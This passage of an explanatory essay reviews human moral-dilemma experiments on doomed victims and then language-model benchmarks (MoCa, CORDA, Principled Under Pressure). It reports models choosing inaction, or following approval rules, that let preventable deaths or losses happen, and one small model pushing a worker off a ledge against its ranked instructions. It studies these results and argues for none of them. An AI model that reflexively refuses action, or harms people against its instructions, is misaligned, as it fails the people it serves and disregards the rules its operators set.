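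In every one of these stories, the killing also saves more people than it kills. The leniency may not extend to shooting the man on the railway line, which saves nobody.

### Can such experiments show which rule is right?

A majority can be wrong about a moral question, and some of the other influences on these judgments are hard to defend as moral reasons. The American students approved of directly killing a doomed victim in 71% of cases if it also saved their own lives, but in 57% if it saved only others. Few people would want a planner to copy that preference. Huebner and colleagues also found that people were less willing to accept harm to someone who faced a mechanical threat than to someone who faced a human or natural one. It is unclear why danger from a machine should give a doomed person more protection from a rescuer. Anyone who argues that a rule should consider inevitability because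 people do must explain why the rule should ignore these other influences.

Wording can also change the answers, and a principle that someone applies under only one wording is weak evidence of how they judge harm. Christensen and colleagues left "kill" and "save" out of their final questions because earlier research had found that "kill" pushes people towards inaction and "save" towards action.

The experiments are better at testing claims about what people believe. The do-no-harm rule permits sacrificing someone only if they are already doomed. If the American students had followed it, their approval would have risen from 0% when the victim would otherwise have lived to 100% when the victim was doomed, but it rose from 51% to 69%. Inevitability therefore influences people's judgments but doesn't fully determine them. The formal ban on harm as a means fits the Spanish results no better. It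 forbids pushing a man into the path of a tram even if he is doomed, but the Spanish students largely stopped distinguishing between harm as a means and harm as a side effect when the victim was doomed.

May (2014), who surveyed experiments of this kind, suggests that intentions, actions and personal harm influence moral judgment because they affect how involved the agent is in bringing about an outcome. Inevitability doesn't fit this explanation easily, because a rescuer who throws a patient out of a helicopter is equally involved in the death whether or not the helicopter was going to crash. People seem to consider what the victim loses as well as what the agent does.

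### Language models in 2023

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models respond to the same features of a story as people do. They collected 62 moral stories from four papers and had two experts label each story's features, including whether the harm was avoidable or inevitable. Twenty-five people gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the action in each story was permissible. The researchers compared average approval for stories with inevitable harm and stories with avoidable harm.

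By this measure, ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 were much more lenient about inevitable harm than the smaller or older models. But their judgments did not generally match people's. No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less accepting of personal force. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict most often, on 41.9% of the stories. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%, because the researchers gave that label to the 29 of 62 stories on which people were roughly evenly split.

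These models are long out of date, and the comparison has the same weakness as the human experiments that the stories came from. Stories with inevitable harm may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences may have affected the models' answers.

### Why might a model refuse to sacrifice someone who is doomed?

Suppose a model answers that the rescuer must not throw the patient out of the helicopter, even though everyone, including the patient, will die otherwise. The model may have failed to infer that the patient will die either way. It may have inferred this but given it no weight. Or it may reject any option that looks like harming somebody, regardless of the rest of the story.

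Nie and colleagues' study contains some evidence about whether models miss such facts. After a few examples, one version of GPT-3.5 labelled the moral features of the stories correctly 70.9% of the time. This figure, which covers all the features together, is better than guessing between two labels but leaves many errors. The researchers also asked four models to explain answers that had differed from people's. On moral stories, an older model misstated the facts in three of ten explanations, Claude v1 in two, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 in none. Misreading was a plausible explanation for weak models but a poor one for the best models of 2023. Those best models must also have given inevitability some weight, if their greater leniency was a response to it.

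In their explanations, Claude v1, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often seemed to follow a fixed principle whatever the circumstances, and they tended not to act even when acting would have saved more people. This impression comes from a few answers, all chosen because the model had disagreed with people.

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) provides stronger evidence of such a habit. It tests ten models from companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models are small or medium-sized by current standards, with between 4 and 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The test has 90 dilemmas, and each prompt lists the possible actions, their consequences and what happens if the model does nothing. In half of the tests, the prompt also gives a ranked list of moral rules and tells the model to follow it strictly. One list puts minimizing harm to humans first, then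 harm to animals, then harm to robots.

Four of the dilemmas involve the same numbers, with one person dying so that five can live:

| Action that saves the five | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Pull a lever to divert a tram | all ten pulled it in over 90% of runs |
| Push a large person off a footbridge | nine of ten chose inaction in over half of runs |
| Throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat | almost never followed the instruction to minimize harm |
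| Kill a healthy patient for their organs | almost never followed the instruction to minimize harm |

The models behaved this way even when told to minimize human harm above everything else. A model that couldn't compare five deaths with one, or gave the comparison no weight, wouldn't be expected to pull the lever so reliably. The dilemmas differed in how directly the model had to harm somebody, so an aversion to direct harm explains the results best.

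Other failures came from bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues gave Command-R 7B, a small model from Cohere, a scenario in which it could save either a maintenance worker or four prototype robots from a fire. The instructions ranked humans above robots, but the model pushed the worker off a ledge, explaining that the robots could go on to rescue other humans. A model that avoided every action that looked harmful would not have done this. Across the whole test, models chose the wrong action both with and without the ranked rules in 14.0% to 27.4% of cases, and similar bad reasoning probably caused some of those errors.

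When the models failed, they usually chose the option of doing nothing, and very few of the failures were refusals to answer. Nine models refused fewer than 2.6% of the prompts, although GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 19.0%. The test counts a refusal as inaction, since people in the story die either way.

Singh and colleagues attribute the aversion to safety training, in which developers reward a model for avoiding harmful outputs. That is plausible, but they did not compare the models before and after this training. People are also more willing to pull the lever than to push the man, so a model could have learned this distinction from human writing.

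Of the four dilemmas, the lifeboat is the most like the helicopter. If the boat would otherwise sink with everyone in it, the victim would die anyway, and the models' reluctance suggests that this did little to overcome their aversion to direct harm. But the test did not vary whether the victim would have died anyway, so we can't tell how much weight the models gave to it. Researchers could test this directly by presenting the same action twice, changing only whether the victim would die anyway, and asking the model in a separate conversation whether the victim would survive if nobody acted. A wrong answer would show that the model had missed this fact. If the model answered correctly and became more lenient about pulling a lever but still refused to push, aversion to direct harm would better explain the refusal.

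### When a written rule lets a loss happen

Models can also let harm happen because they are following a rule. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this with 264 scenarios in which an agent must get approval before acting, but waiting will cause a loss to someone who isn't there. The agent has three options: follow the rule and let the loss happen, break the rule openly and prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but is too late to prevent the loss. The agent gains nothing personally by breaking the rule. Claude and GPT models wrote 270 candidate scenarios, and Reblitz-Richardson kept those in which two other models agreed that following the rule was the more harmful choice.

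In planning terms, the loss is avoidable because one of the three options prevents it. It is unavoidable only if plans that break the rule don't count as available.

Reblitz-Richardson asked two small models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to reason about what was at stake before choosing. In a comparison condition, the models restated the situation at similar length without evaluating it. Compared with restating, reasoning made OLMo 7.6 percentage points less likely to break the rule to prevent the loss, and Llama 5.0 points less likely. OLMo became more likely to follow the rule and let the loss happen. Llama became more likely to contact the approver and slightly less likely to simply let the loss happen.

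GPT-OSS-20B changed much more. The table covers the 258 scenarios in which it gave an identifiable answer after reasoning.

| Choice | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule and let the loss happen | 27 | 84 |
| Contact the approver, too late | 91 | 109 |
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | 140 | 65 |

The two columns come from slightly different procedures. Without reasoning, the model had to pick a letter immediately, and the researcher combined its choices over eight orderings of the options. After reasoning, it gave one answer. Still, the model switched directly between breaking the rule and following it in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. The difference in procedure alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

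A failure to notice that the loss could be prevented explains these results poorly. Before reasoning about the stakes, Llama gave about 85% of its probability to the one option in three that prevented the loss, compared with about 33% for random guessing. An aversion to direct harm doesn't explain the results either, since breaking the rule hurts nobody in these scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that reasoning moves models towards the stated rule, so it protects people only when the rule does. The evidence for this is good for OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B but weaker for Llama. In a separate set of scenarios where the rule usually protected people, reasoning lowered Llama's rule-breaking by 35 points, about seven times as much as in these scenarios. Llama may therefore have given some weight to the loss as well, although the two sets of scenarios differ in other ways.

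Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios by hand and would have broken the rule in nine. But the scenarios state as fact that the loss is real and that breaking the rule will prevent it. An agent doing real work could be wrong about either, and organizations require approval partly to catch such mistakes. An operator could reasonably prefer a model that waits for approval, and would then have to write any emergency exceptions into the rule.
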